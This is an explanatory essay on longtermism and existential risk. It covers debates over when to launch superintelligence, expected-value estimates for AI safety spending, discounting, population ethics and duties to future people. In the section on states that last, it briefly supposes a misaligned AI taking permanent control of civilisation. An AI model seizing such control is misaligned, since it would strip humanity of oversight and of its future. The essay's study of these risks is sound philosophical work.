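# Longtermism and imminent existential risk: duties to future generations and the weighing of AI's dangers against its benefits

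## Longtermism, existential risk and imminence: the terms

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of its practical force comes from existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. If such a catastrophe is close, longtermism seems to give people alive today an urgent duty to prevent it. Advanced artificial intelligence makes that duty hard to work out because it might end humanity's future but might also save a great many lives.

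Suppose a developer has built a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking that give power over the world. The developer can launch it now and risk killing everyone, or hold it back while researchers work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that waiting could also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a well-behaved superintelligence might cure.

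Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the table, but without the operation a small daily risk keeps accumulating, and the only good reason to wait is that a more skilful surgeon may turn up. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares it instead to a taxi driver offering to jump a bridge that has begun to lift, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The assumptions in each comparison determine its answer. The patient is dying anyway and stands to gain years of life, while the passengers are in no danger until the driver puts them in it. Häggström concedes that the taxi is a poor match in several ways. For example, the odds on the bridge are known, and the driver asks permission. Both comparisons also leave out people not yet born, who are longtermism's main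 concern.

### Existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom (2013), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. A risk is existential if it could cause the early end of intelligent life from Earth, or do drastic and lasting damage to that life's chances of developing in a desirable way.

The wording is more complicated than "human extinction" for reasons that the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is that it will end early. The biological species also doesn't matter in itself, so it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that a biologist would classify them as something else. Greaves extends this point to artificial successors, provided they are intelligent and can have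 experiences, which becomes contentious when AI is what replaces humanity.

Survival alone is not enough, either. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a remnant living at subsistence level, who never rebuild. Another is a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world. Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four classes:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology it could feasibly have;
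- flawed realization, in which humanity gets there in a dismal form that nobody can repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there in good shape and later loses its prospects for good.

Permanent stagnation matters to the developer's choice because, on this definition, banning superintelligence forever might cause an existential catastrophe if the ban kept the world from ever reaching technological maturity. A pause of a few years would not cause one in this way, as long as it ended.

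### Weak and strong longtermism

Many people who favour long-range planning would not call themselves longtermists. The difference is partly one of timescale, since appeals to think ahead about climate or poverty usually concern the coming decades, or perhaps the next century. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, eds., 2025) describes longtermism as taking seriously the idea that what people should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away.

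The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* page gives two definitions from the philosopher William MacAskill. The weak form of longtermism makes the long-run future *a* key moral priority of our time, and the strong form makes it *the* key moral priority. The weak form is compatible with giving a great deal of weight to other things.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, make the strong form more precise by dividing it into a claim about value and a claim about duty. Axiological strong longtermism holds that in the most important decisions people face today, the options that are best in expectation are also near-best for the far future (beyond about a hundred years) and do most of their good there. Deontic strong longtermism is the further claim that in those decisions one *ought* to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. Someone can accept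 the claim about value and reject the one about duty, for instance by holding that rights or promises sometimes forbid the option with the best results.

In their claim about value, Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100 on average. They argue that the best spending on the far future does many times more good than even this.

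### Expected value, and whose lives count

The option that is "best in expectation" has the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Häggström's example, if releasing an AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 8,000. Häggström considers that a lot of deaths for one product. By Bostrom's count of daily deaths, about that many people ordinarily die in a little over an hour, so the same calculation could favour release if the model would end most of those deaths even a day sooner. Häggström does not treat the calculation as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

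Bostrom's 2013 paper uses "probability" to mean the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. In his example, a cave is unsafe for you to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside, even if the cave is in fact empty. The probabilities here are not frequencies, because there are no past launches of superintelligence in which to count disasters.

The sum of 8,000 deaths also counts only people who are alive. Two views that recur throughout the debate disagree about whether this is the right way to count. On the impersonal view, the good lives of people who might come to exist also matter, whoever they turn out to be. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only insofar as they are better or worse for particular people, which in the debate over AI timing means people now alive. The choice between these views affects how bad extinction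 is. Greaves observes that if the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, early extinction is naturally enormously bad. It is much less clear how bad extinction is on a person-affecting view.

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts a person-affecting view for the sake of analysis. In its models, launching superintelligence is often the better choice even when the chance of catastrophe is high. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this focus on the living very uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make far-future people central to the subject. Bostrom does not present the result as final. A note at the head of the paper's online version says that the original plan included an impersonal analysis and that factors outside the paper also affect which timeline would be best overall.

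### What "imminent" can mean

People who call a catastrophe imminent may mean that it is near in time, that it is probable, or that the last chance to prevent it is near. These often occur together, but not always. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that is almost certain to strike Earth in sixty years, and only a rocket launched within the next three years can deflect it. The impact is probable but distant, and the last chance to prevent it is near. Now suppose a developer plans to launch a system next month that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That catastrophe would be near in time, but it is very improbable.

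Lawyers have debated the same distinction. The traditional doctrine of self-defence permits force only against an imminent attack. But a captive whose kidnapper intends to kill him in a week may have his only chance to overpower the guard tonight, and waiting until the attack is imminent would be fatal. *Self Defense Without Imminence* (2019), a law article, argues for dropping the requirement because, when force is necessary to stop an attack, also requiring imminence rules out the only defence available. On this reasoning, nearness in time matters mostly as evidence that force is necessary, since a close threat is usually more certain than a distant one and leaves less time for something else to avert it.

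For superintelligence, the most important sense of imminence is how soon the last chance to prevent a disaster will come, which is also the hardest to put a date on. If there is a single launch, the last chance is the moment before it. Bostrom acknowledges that he assumes a single launch for simplicity, and the real process may be a long run of small advances and deployments. In that case, the last good opportunity could pass well before anyone sees harm, or there could be many opportunities, none of them final.

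Urgency, or how soon one must act, is also separate from importance, or how much is at stake. In Häggström's taxi example, crossing before the bridge lifts is urgent because the driver has only seconds, but it matters little because it would save only five minutes. The eventual fate of the Earth is important but not urgent. The planet may stay habitable for around another billion years, and everything on it depends on what people do before that time runs out, but nobody has to start this decade.

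Some longtermists think their whole project is more like the second case. *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the view that the main task today is to prepare for a more decisive time later, for instance by saving and growing resources. A patient longtermist can agree that the future matters enormously and still deny that this generation faces an emergency. The size of the future therefore cannot make a duty urgent without some evidence about timing.

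### Where the idea came from

The thought experiment behind most of this literature takes up about a page near the end of a long book. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks the reader to compare three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compares three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He asks which of the two steps down is greater. He expects most people to pick the step from peace to the 99% war, but he thinks the step from 99% to 100% is very much greater.

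At today's population of about eight billion, the step from peace to the 99% war adds more than 7.9 billion deaths, and the step from there to the 100% war adds about 80 million. So the number of deaths cannot explain Parfit's answer. He argued that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion more years. Survivors of the 99% war could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them, which the 100% war would prevent. He expected agreement from two groups with little else in common. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness, while people who care little for sums of happiness would mourn the art, the science and the progress towards a just world that would never come.

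The comparison depends on the survivors recovering. If the remaining 1% never rebuilt, the 99% war would also be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, and much of the difference between the two wars would disappear. Someone who counts only the interests of people alive at the time of the war has good reason to give the answer Parfit rejects.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" and classed such risks as global and terminal, meaning that they affect all of humankind and either annihilate it or cripple it irreversibly. His 2013 paper quotes Parfit's comparison and draws from it a rule of thumb, "maxipok", under which people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, partly because talk of reducing existential risk did not pick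 out the view he had in mind. Someone can want to prevent extinction purely for the sake of people alive today.

Two books then brought these ideas to general readers. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) treats existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage reproduced in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord includes cases where very little of that potential remains. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes the broader case for longtermism.

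### The argument

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, lay out what they call the standard argument. It holds that new technologies pose a worrying level of existential risk, which society could reduce significantly. All of humanity's future is at stake, and nearly all of it lies more than a century away. Even a small reduction in the risk therefore has more expected value than anything one could do to improve the next hundred years.

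Greaves and Tarsney limit the argument to the value of actions and leave open what anyone ought to do. They add that it may call for only a modest shift of resources, perhaps less than 2% of world output, towards a few technological dangers. The argument supports an urgent duty of caution about AI only if we add a premise that connects value to duty and another about the harm caution might do, since delay may lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented. With those premises added, the argument runs as follows.

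1. The future could be vastly valuable if humanity avoids existential catastrophe.
2. That value gives people now alive a duty to protect it.
3. An existential catastrophe from AI is near, in the sense that it is likely enough to take seriously and the time left to prevent it is short.
4. People now alive can reduce the danger, for example by delaying a launch until the system is safer.
5. The benefits they would forgo by being cautious do not outweigh the reduction in danger.

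Therefore, people now alive have an urgent duty to reduce the danger, even if that means waiting longer for what AI could give them.

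## The value of the long-run future

In the best-known argument that the future could be vastly valuable, Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people may yet live and how far a sum of money could improve the odds for them, and multiply the two. They compare the product with what the same money would do if spent on bednets. They initially assume that value is total welfare, that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs, and that expected value is the right guide under uncertainty. Their arithmetic is correct, so the disagreement is about these assumptions and the numbers they use.

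### How many people there could be

A mammal species typically lasts between half a million and six million years, and the United Nations projects that world population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ten billion lives per century for a million years would total a hundred trillion (10¹⁴). Greaves and MacAskill call this their restricted estimate because it assigns zero probability to space settlement and to digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers).

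Greaves and MacAskill borrow scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry in which future people would total 10²⁷ if biological people settled the solar system, 10³⁶ if they filled the Milky Way, and 10⁴⁵ if digital minds filled it. Because these totals are so far apart, the expected number of future people depends almost entirely on the largest scenario given any credence. A 0.01% chance that biological people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² to that number, while a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it.

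Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as the lowest reasonable estimate. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the biological Milky Way scenario is enough to produce this figure. They share the worry that a case built on it alone would rest on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they repeat their calculations with the restricted estimate and with a low estimate of 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system.

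Even the restricted estimate makes a strong assumption, that humanity will last a million years on average. Someone who expects technological dangers to stay high for centuries will reject it. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) reaches the same figure of 10¹⁴ by supposing a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A reader who rejects the million-year average can still reach the estimate by accepting this small chance of a very long future.

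Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a wider range of estimates. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support 10³⁴ or more biological human life-years. If minds run on computers, the figure rises to 10⁵⁴ life-years, or about 10⁵² lives of a hundred years. These figures are lower bounds on what is possible if things go well. They are not weighted by probability, so they can't be compared directly with Greaves and MacAskill's expected numbers. Even using the smallest figure, 10¹⁶ lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

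### States that last

A large future would not matter to a present choice if the choice's effects faded away. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it holds for some decisions. They reply that some states of the world tend to persist once reached. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball rolling about a windy putting green. The ball keeps moving until it drops into a hole, where it stays.

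Human extinction is the clearest example of a lasting state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Survival also tends to persist, though less firmly, and preventing one catastrophe is worth much less if another would soon cause extinction anyway. The argument also requires that the world has not yet settled into a lasting state, and that someone can change the odds of which one it enters. Greaves and MacAskill add states in which civilisation continues under lasting control. A misaligned AI might take over, or an authoritarian ruler who got superintelligence first might hand power to a successor system built with the ruler's goals. Software can replicate and does not age, so such a regime could last as long as civilisation does.

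In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, Ord (2025) plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time and treats the value of the whole future as the area under it. Preventing extinction keeps the curve from dropping to zero for good, so the gain grows with both how long humanity then survives and the average height of the curve over that time.

A smaller catastrophe might also have permanent effects. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, compare the share of future lives that a disaster destroys with the share of present lives. Extinction destroys 100% of both. A disaster that kills 10% of people now and leaves every later generation 10% smaller also destroys equal shares of both. So for each present life at stake, preventing extinction does more good than preventing the smaller disaster only if the population would partly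 recover from the smaller one.

The fertility models that Alexandrie and Eden examine do not guarantee that population recovers after a disaster. When a disaster kills people but spares buildings and machines, only the Malthusian model, in which population grows until resources limit it, clearly predicts a recovery. None of the models predicts a recovery when people, capital and natural resources all shrink in the same proportion. This analysis leaves the value of preventing extinction unchanged but weakens the case for prioritizing it over preventing other large disasters.

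### The AI safety example

Greaves and MacAskill say openly that no hard evidence exists on what AI safety spending achieves. They use numbers that they consider very cautious:

1. They assume a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction.
2. They assume that $1 billion of carefully aimed spending would avert 1% of those catastrophes.
3. So $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.1% × 1%, which is 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.
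4. If the effect scales in proportion, $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion.
5. Multiplying by the expected number of future people gives the equivalent of a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one.

Spending $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives, so AI safety comes out 4,000 times more effective even on the restricted estimate. Greaves and MacAskill make similar calculations for two other dangers. The table gives the expected lives per $100.

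| | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, pandemic preparedness is slightly less cost-effective than bednets, and further asteroid detection is about 800 times less cost-effective. Only AI safety still does better than bednets, but its estimate has the least certain inputs of the three. Asteroid risk can be estimated more reliably because astronomers can count asteroids. Surveys offer some support for the assumed 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe, since the experts whom Greaves and MacAskill cite put it at 1–10%, but the assumption that $1 billion would avert 1% of that risk is a guess.

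The margin of 4,000 would disappear if the guesses for the size of the risk and the share of it that $1 billion removes were each about 63 times too high. Greaves and MacAskill give an example of inputs that would defeat their case: a 0.001% risk, of which $1 billion removes 0.001%. On the restricted estimate, $100 then saves 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call that combination unreasonable but concede that the point is contentious. If both guesses are right, spending to reduce the risk would match bednets with only about 25 billion expected future people, roughly three times the number alive now.

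The calculation also reflects conditions in 2021, when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill consider this neglect crucial because each additional $100 achieves less as a field receives more funding. Their figure of 100 lives per $100 is for money spent on research, so it doesn't apply to a pause in AI development, which might result in deaths.

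### Whether an extra happy life counts

These sums rely on the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. As Andreas Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, this view implies that an extra good life always makes the outcome better, and by the same amount however many people already exist.

For any population of very happy people, the total view ranks some much larger population higher, even though each life in it is barely worth living. Parfit named this well-known problem the repugnant conclusion. The total view does not imply that governments should simply increase the population, because, as the textbook chapter *Population Ethics* points out, indiscriminate growth might lower the quality of lives. But the 10²⁴ figure is persuasive partly because the total view lets numbers outweigh quality.

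Critical-level views count adding a life as an improvement only when its welfare exceeds some positive level. If the level is 2, a life at 5 adds 3 to the total and a life at 1 subtracts 1, even if the person living it is glad to be alive. A vast future of lives that are worth living but below the critical level could then be worse than a future with no people.

Many people would go further and deny that creating happy people adds any value. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, considers an act that creates extra people and affects nobody else. We ought not to do it if their lives would certainly be bad, and we may do it but need not if their lives would certainly be good. The usual defence is that someone with a miserable life has a complaint about being created, whereas a happy person who never exists has none. On this view, the absence of 10¹⁴ happy people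 is no reason in itself to prevent extinction. If the AI calculation counts only the eight billion people alive today, $100 of safety work saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as the same money spent on bednets.

The asymmetry can seem to favour extinction, because future people who are miserable count against carrying on while happy ones count for nothing. Mogensen replies that this reasoning adds something bad to something neutral and assumes that the result must be bad. An argument from the philosopher John Broome gives believers in neutrality reason to deny that assumption. Suppose Afryea exists alone with a welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok with a welfare of 1 is neutral. If both had 4 instead, that would be better than 5 and 1, because the total is higher and the shares are equal. Two people at 4 therefore can't be worse than Afryea alone at 5, although Afryea has lost a point and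 the only other change was neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out losses.

Neutrality also cancels out gains. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, uses this point against critics who hope neutrality will weaken the case for longtermism, and returns to the theme in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. One such critic, the philosopher Kieran Setiya, objects to Parfit's comparison of peace with the two wars because the gap between the 99% war and extinction consists of people who would otherwise have been born. Steele agrees that neutrality removes this large gap, because it plausibly makes the two outcomes impossible to rank. But it plausibly makes peace and extinction impossible to rank too. Anyone who relies on neutrality may therefore be unable to say that peace is better than extinction, which is a serious drawback of using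 it to avoid longtermism's calculations.

Someone who holds a person-affecting view can still accept the case for improving a future that will exist anyway. If an AI took permanent control of a civilisation that lasted millions of years, a great many beings would live under it, and their lives could go well or badly. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this difference matters on nearly every plausible view.

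A good regime and a bad one would contain different individuals, so hardly anyone in the good one would be better off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this difficulty the non-identity problem. Thomas calls person-affecting views "wide" if they still favor the happier group and "narrow" if they need not. Even on narrow views, creating miserable people can be objectionable, and Thomas concludes that a great many versions support making bad future lives fewer and less severe. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that neither kind is defensible, because narrow views imply at least one of three implausible verdicts in one test case and wide views face problems in another.

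Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI would be lower on a person-affecting view. Its 0.1% risk figure covers any AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they do not separate catastrophes that end humanity from those that leave a large population living badly. On a person-affecting view, future lives count only in the second case, so the estimate of 100 lives per $100 would fall by the share of the risk that is extinction alone.

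### Discounting

Economists routinely give later benefits less weight, and at any fixed rate the far future soon counts for almost nothing. Whether that is a mistake depends on the reason for the discount. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* sets out the standard formula, which goes back to Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the overall yearly discount rate, and δ is pure time preference, a discount on welfare just because it comes later. Consumption grows at rate g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With δ at 1%, η at 1 and g at 2%, r is 3%.

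The growth term applies to money. If people a century from now are much richer than we are, an extra $100 will do less for them than for a poor person today. Greaves and colleagues point out that joy and pain do not lose value in this way. Growth is therefore no reason to discount the number of future lives.

Pure time preference shrinks the value of the long-run future. At a rate of 1% a year, saving one person today would matter as much as saving about 20,000 people in 1,000 years' time. Greaves and colleagues ask whether you should save one person from torture in ten years' time or two people in a hundred years' time, and they think you should clearly save the two. At a 1% rate, saving the one would matter more, because the extra ninety years reduce the weight of each later victim by a factor of about 2.4.

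The same rate defeats Greaves and MacAskill's argument, as they acknowledge. Their restricted estimate amounts to 100 million lives a year for a million years. At 1%, that stream is worth only about 10 billion lives today, and the estimate for AI drops from 100 lives per $100 to 0.01. Even if digital minds filled the Milky Way 10,000 years from now and lived there for ever, at 10³⁴ lives per century, all of them together would count for less than a billionth of one present life.

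Greaves and MacAskill report a near-consensus among moral philosophers for a zero discount rate on welfare, and reasonably widespread support among economists, though only 38% of the experts on discounting in the economists' survey they cite agreed. Some philosophers also dissent. Kian Mintz-Woo, for example, defends a positive rate for decisions under risk. Still, a positive rate needs a strong defence, because it can count one person's torture as worse than two people's just because it happens earlier.

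The chance of extinction is a better reason to discount than pure time preference. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out every year, the chance that anyone would be alive in 1,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000. Discounting for this chance has almost the same effect on the sum as pure time preference, but people living then would still matter fully if they existed. An expected number of future people already includes the chance of extinction, so discounting for it again would count it twice. Unlike pure time preference, the chance of extinction is also something people can change.

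### Whether the future would be good

A vast number of future lives adds value only if those lives are good on balance. Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen points out that this is far weaker than saying they will. In one global survey, about 84% of people said they were very or quite happy. Some philosophers suspect that people exaggerate their happiness, and the survey is in any case weak evidence about how good lives will be over the next million years.

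People are also a small minority of the creatures that can suffer. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, argue that animals' interests probably dominate the calculation unless we give their welfare implausibly little weight. It is unclear whether counting those interests makes human survival more or less valuable. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, many of them perhaps with lives not worth living, and human extinction would end this. Humans also displace wild animals, which is bad if most of those animals have lives worth living and good if most do not. Mogensen finds the arguments that suffering predominates in nature far from conclusive.

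Suppose the future will be either good or equally bad, and that the AI catastrophe is extinction. With a 60% chance of a good future, the restricted AI figure falls from 100 lives per $100 to 20, which is still far better than bednets. At 50% it is zero. At 49%, preventing extinction does harm equivalent to two deaths per $100. The size of the future magnifies any belief about its quality, so when the chance of a good future is near 50%, a small change of opinion can reverse whether preventing extinction does good or harm.

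Mogensen has closely examined the arguments for welcoming extinction and still favours survival, according to Qureshi and Wiblin, who published an interview recorded in December 2025. For those who are more pessimistic, Greaves and MacAskill point to cases where civilisation continues whatever we do. If the future is likely to be bad, keeping humanity alive is no longer a benefit, but making that future less bad matters as much as ever. A pessimist who accepts this has less reason to fear an AI that kills everyone than one that keeps a miserable civilisation going. To improve the future, Browning and Veit would start with values, so that concern for animals takes hold before the design of AI systems fixes the values of the future.

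## From value to duty: what is owed to future generations

An option can be the best available without being morally required. Giving a kidney to a stranger would probably do more good than keeping it, but hardly anyone thinks you must give it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen describes two familiar sources of this gap between value and duty. Side-constraints, such as other people's rights, forbid some acts that would have excellent results. Prerogatives allow people to give their own interests extra weight, so a good act becomes optional when it would require too great a sacrifice.

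### The stakes principle

Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap by arguing for deontic strong longtermism on the grounds that minor constraints and costs give way when enough value is at stake.

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and the personal cost is comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option. This is the stakes principle.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet those conditions.
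3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.
4. In those decisions, the near-best options are near-best for the far future (axiological strong longtermism).

Therefore, in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future.

If someone in a rich country has already decided to give away $10,000, sending the money to AI safety instead of bednets would do 4,000 times as much good, even on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Switching requires no extra sacrifice from the donor and violates nobody's rights, so by the stakes principle the donor ought to switch.

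The first premise allows some absolute prohibitions, perhaps on torture, and some absolute permissions, perhaps to save one's own child. It only requires lesser prohibitions and permissions to give way when enough is at stake, and most people already believe that they do. Few agree with Kant that you must not lie even when a friend's life depends on it. In wartime, people may be obliged to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives.

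Greaves and MacAskill think the second premise is clearest for decisions about where to give and what career to pursue, and less clear for decisions about how much to give in total or how much a society should spend on the far future. The premise is harder still to defend when the decision is whether to hold back a superintelligence, because people alive now might die as a result of the delay, which is not a minor sacrifice. Anyone who uses the argument to defend a pause has to show that the premise holds in that case too.

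### Small claims against large ones

Mogensen argues that the stakes principle is false, using a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has trapped Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we ought to rescue Jones no matter how many viewers are watching. But if small pleasures add up, leaving him there can be the better outcome by any margin, given a large enough audience. Leaving him there requires no sacrifice from the station, so the stakes principle implies that the station ought to let the match finish, unless his plight itself counts as a serious constraint.

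A defender of the principle could deny that small pleasures add up in this way. Mogensen replies with a chain of comparisons. Sparing many people a pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than sparing Jones, and sparing even more people a slightly milder pain than that would be better again. After enough steps, the pain is only the annoyance of missing some football. If each step is an improvement, then sparing enough people that annoyance is better than sparing Jones.

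The same chain does not work for what we *ought* to do. If you ought to do A rather than B, and B rather than C, it does not always follow that you ought to do A rather than C. Mogensen takes an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a train is about to kill five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let the five die. You ought to let the five die rather than push that one person into the train's path, which would stop the train but leave the person with a life barely worth living. Yet it is not true that you ought to divert the train rather than push, since pushing leaves that person alive and makes nobody worse off than diverting would.

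Mogensen doubts that the dispute over longtermism depends on cases like Jones's, because a better future could bring people much more than an hour of football. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, thinks it does. Many philosophers accept limited aggregation, on which claims add up only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. Heikkinen suggests that humanity's survival would give an enormous number of people a moderate benefit each. Being brought into existence may be good for someone, but perhaps not as good as escaping extreme poverty is for someone who already exists.

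Low probabilities can also make a claim small. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for one of two things:

- a treatment for ten patients, who will certainly die without it and almost certainly live with it;
- AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance.

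The research saves 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But the treatment raises each patient's chance of survival by almost 100 percentage points, while the research raises each citizen's by 0.00005 of a percentage point. To decide whether the citizens' claims are serious enough to be added together, Curran asks whether someone could permissibly refuse to save a life to avoid so small a burden. If Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road, he would be wrong not to cross, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death compares with near-certain death much as a headache compares with death, so Arthur ought to treat the patients.

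A catastrophe kills everyone in the country or no one, so there is no outcome in which fifty people die. Saying that fifty people will die without the research would be roughly right if each citizen's risk were independent of everyone else's, because about a hundred people would then die without it and about fifty with it. The chance that the research makes no difference to anyone is 99.99995%, and Arthur cannot tell the ten patients that he is letting them die because he expects to save others.

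But this reasoning seems to rule out ordinary disaster prevention. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing the ten million inhabitants of a city. A government can either protect the city, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, or pay for one patient's treatment. It surely ought to protect the city, but each inhabitant's claim is tiny compared with the patient's. Curran answers that a government with many such schemes can be nearly certain of saving lives eventually, so it can justify the programme as a whole. Efforts to prevent far-future catastrophes change the odds so little that no feasible number of them would make saving lives nearly certain. Curran admits that this answer leaves problems. For example, a programme with only a 70% chance of saving lives still seems worth having.

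Greaves and MacAskill object that ignoring small chances would rule out duties people plausibly have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have made only a minute difference to any other person's prospects, yet may have had a duty to fight. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the Briton was not passing up a chance to save many identified people.

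Any plausible form of limited aggregation must also allow enough statistical lives to outweigh an identified one. As Mogensen points out, nobody should treat one dying patient instead of running a vaccination campaign that would save millions. Heikkinen accepts this, and therefore stipulates, in the example comparing cash transfers for a thousand poor households with AI research, that the research has greater but not overwhelmingly greater expected value. A margin of 4,000 to one is overwhelming, so it is doubtful that the stipulation fits the choice Greaves and MacAskill have in mind.

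The strength of the objection also depends on how much a single decision lowers the risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, and Curran's reasoning fully applies. But if two more years of work would cut the chance that a launch kills everyone from 10% to 5%, each person has a claim to a five-percentage-point reduction in their risk of death. It is far from obvious that Harry must cross a road when doing so has a 5% chance of killing him, so claims of this size might well add up even on Curran's test. Limited aggregation is therefore a much better argument against a donor's duty to fund research than against a developer's duty to wait.

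### People whose existence depends on the choice

A policy large enough to change the far future will affect which couples meet and when they conceive, and therefore who is born. Parfit's non-identity problem thus applies to duties as well as to comparisons between good and bad futures.

Mogensen uses the case of Hiroko, who plans to have a child, to explain the problem. She has an infection that would cause a child she conceives now to be blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and her child will be able to see. The example assumes that blindness makes a life go somewhat less well, though still well worth living, and readers who disagree can substitute another condition. Most people think Hiroko ought to wait. But a child conceived next year would be a different person. The blind child cannot complain that waiting would have been better for them, because they would never have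 lived if Hiroko had waited.

Mogensen agrees that it would be *better* for Hiroko to wait, but doubts that she has to. She is permitted to have a blind child if the alternative is no child, and to have no child if the alternative is a sighted one. It is then puzzling why she would not be permitted to have a blind child when the alternative is a sighted one. Mogensen concedes that permissions do not always combine in this way, so the argument only puts the burden of explanation on people who think Hiroko has a duty to wait.

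A larger difference in value would not create a duty to wait either. If Hiroko may conceive now, she may presumably do so every time she faces an identical choice. With enough repetitions, the difference in value between always waiting and never waiting can be arbitrarily large.

Mogensen explains how so much value could fail to produce a duty by using the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that justify an act that would otherwise be wrong and reasons that require an act that would otherwise be optional. For example, the chance to save someone's life at great risk to your own justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. But you aren't required to give up an afternoon of video games to attempt the rescue, although you are required to give it up to keep the promise. Mogensen suggests that the goodness of a new life is a reason that only justifies creating it,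 whereas the misery of a bad life can also require us not to create it. This would explain the asymmetry that Thomas describes and why parents are permitted to accept large burdens to have a happy child.

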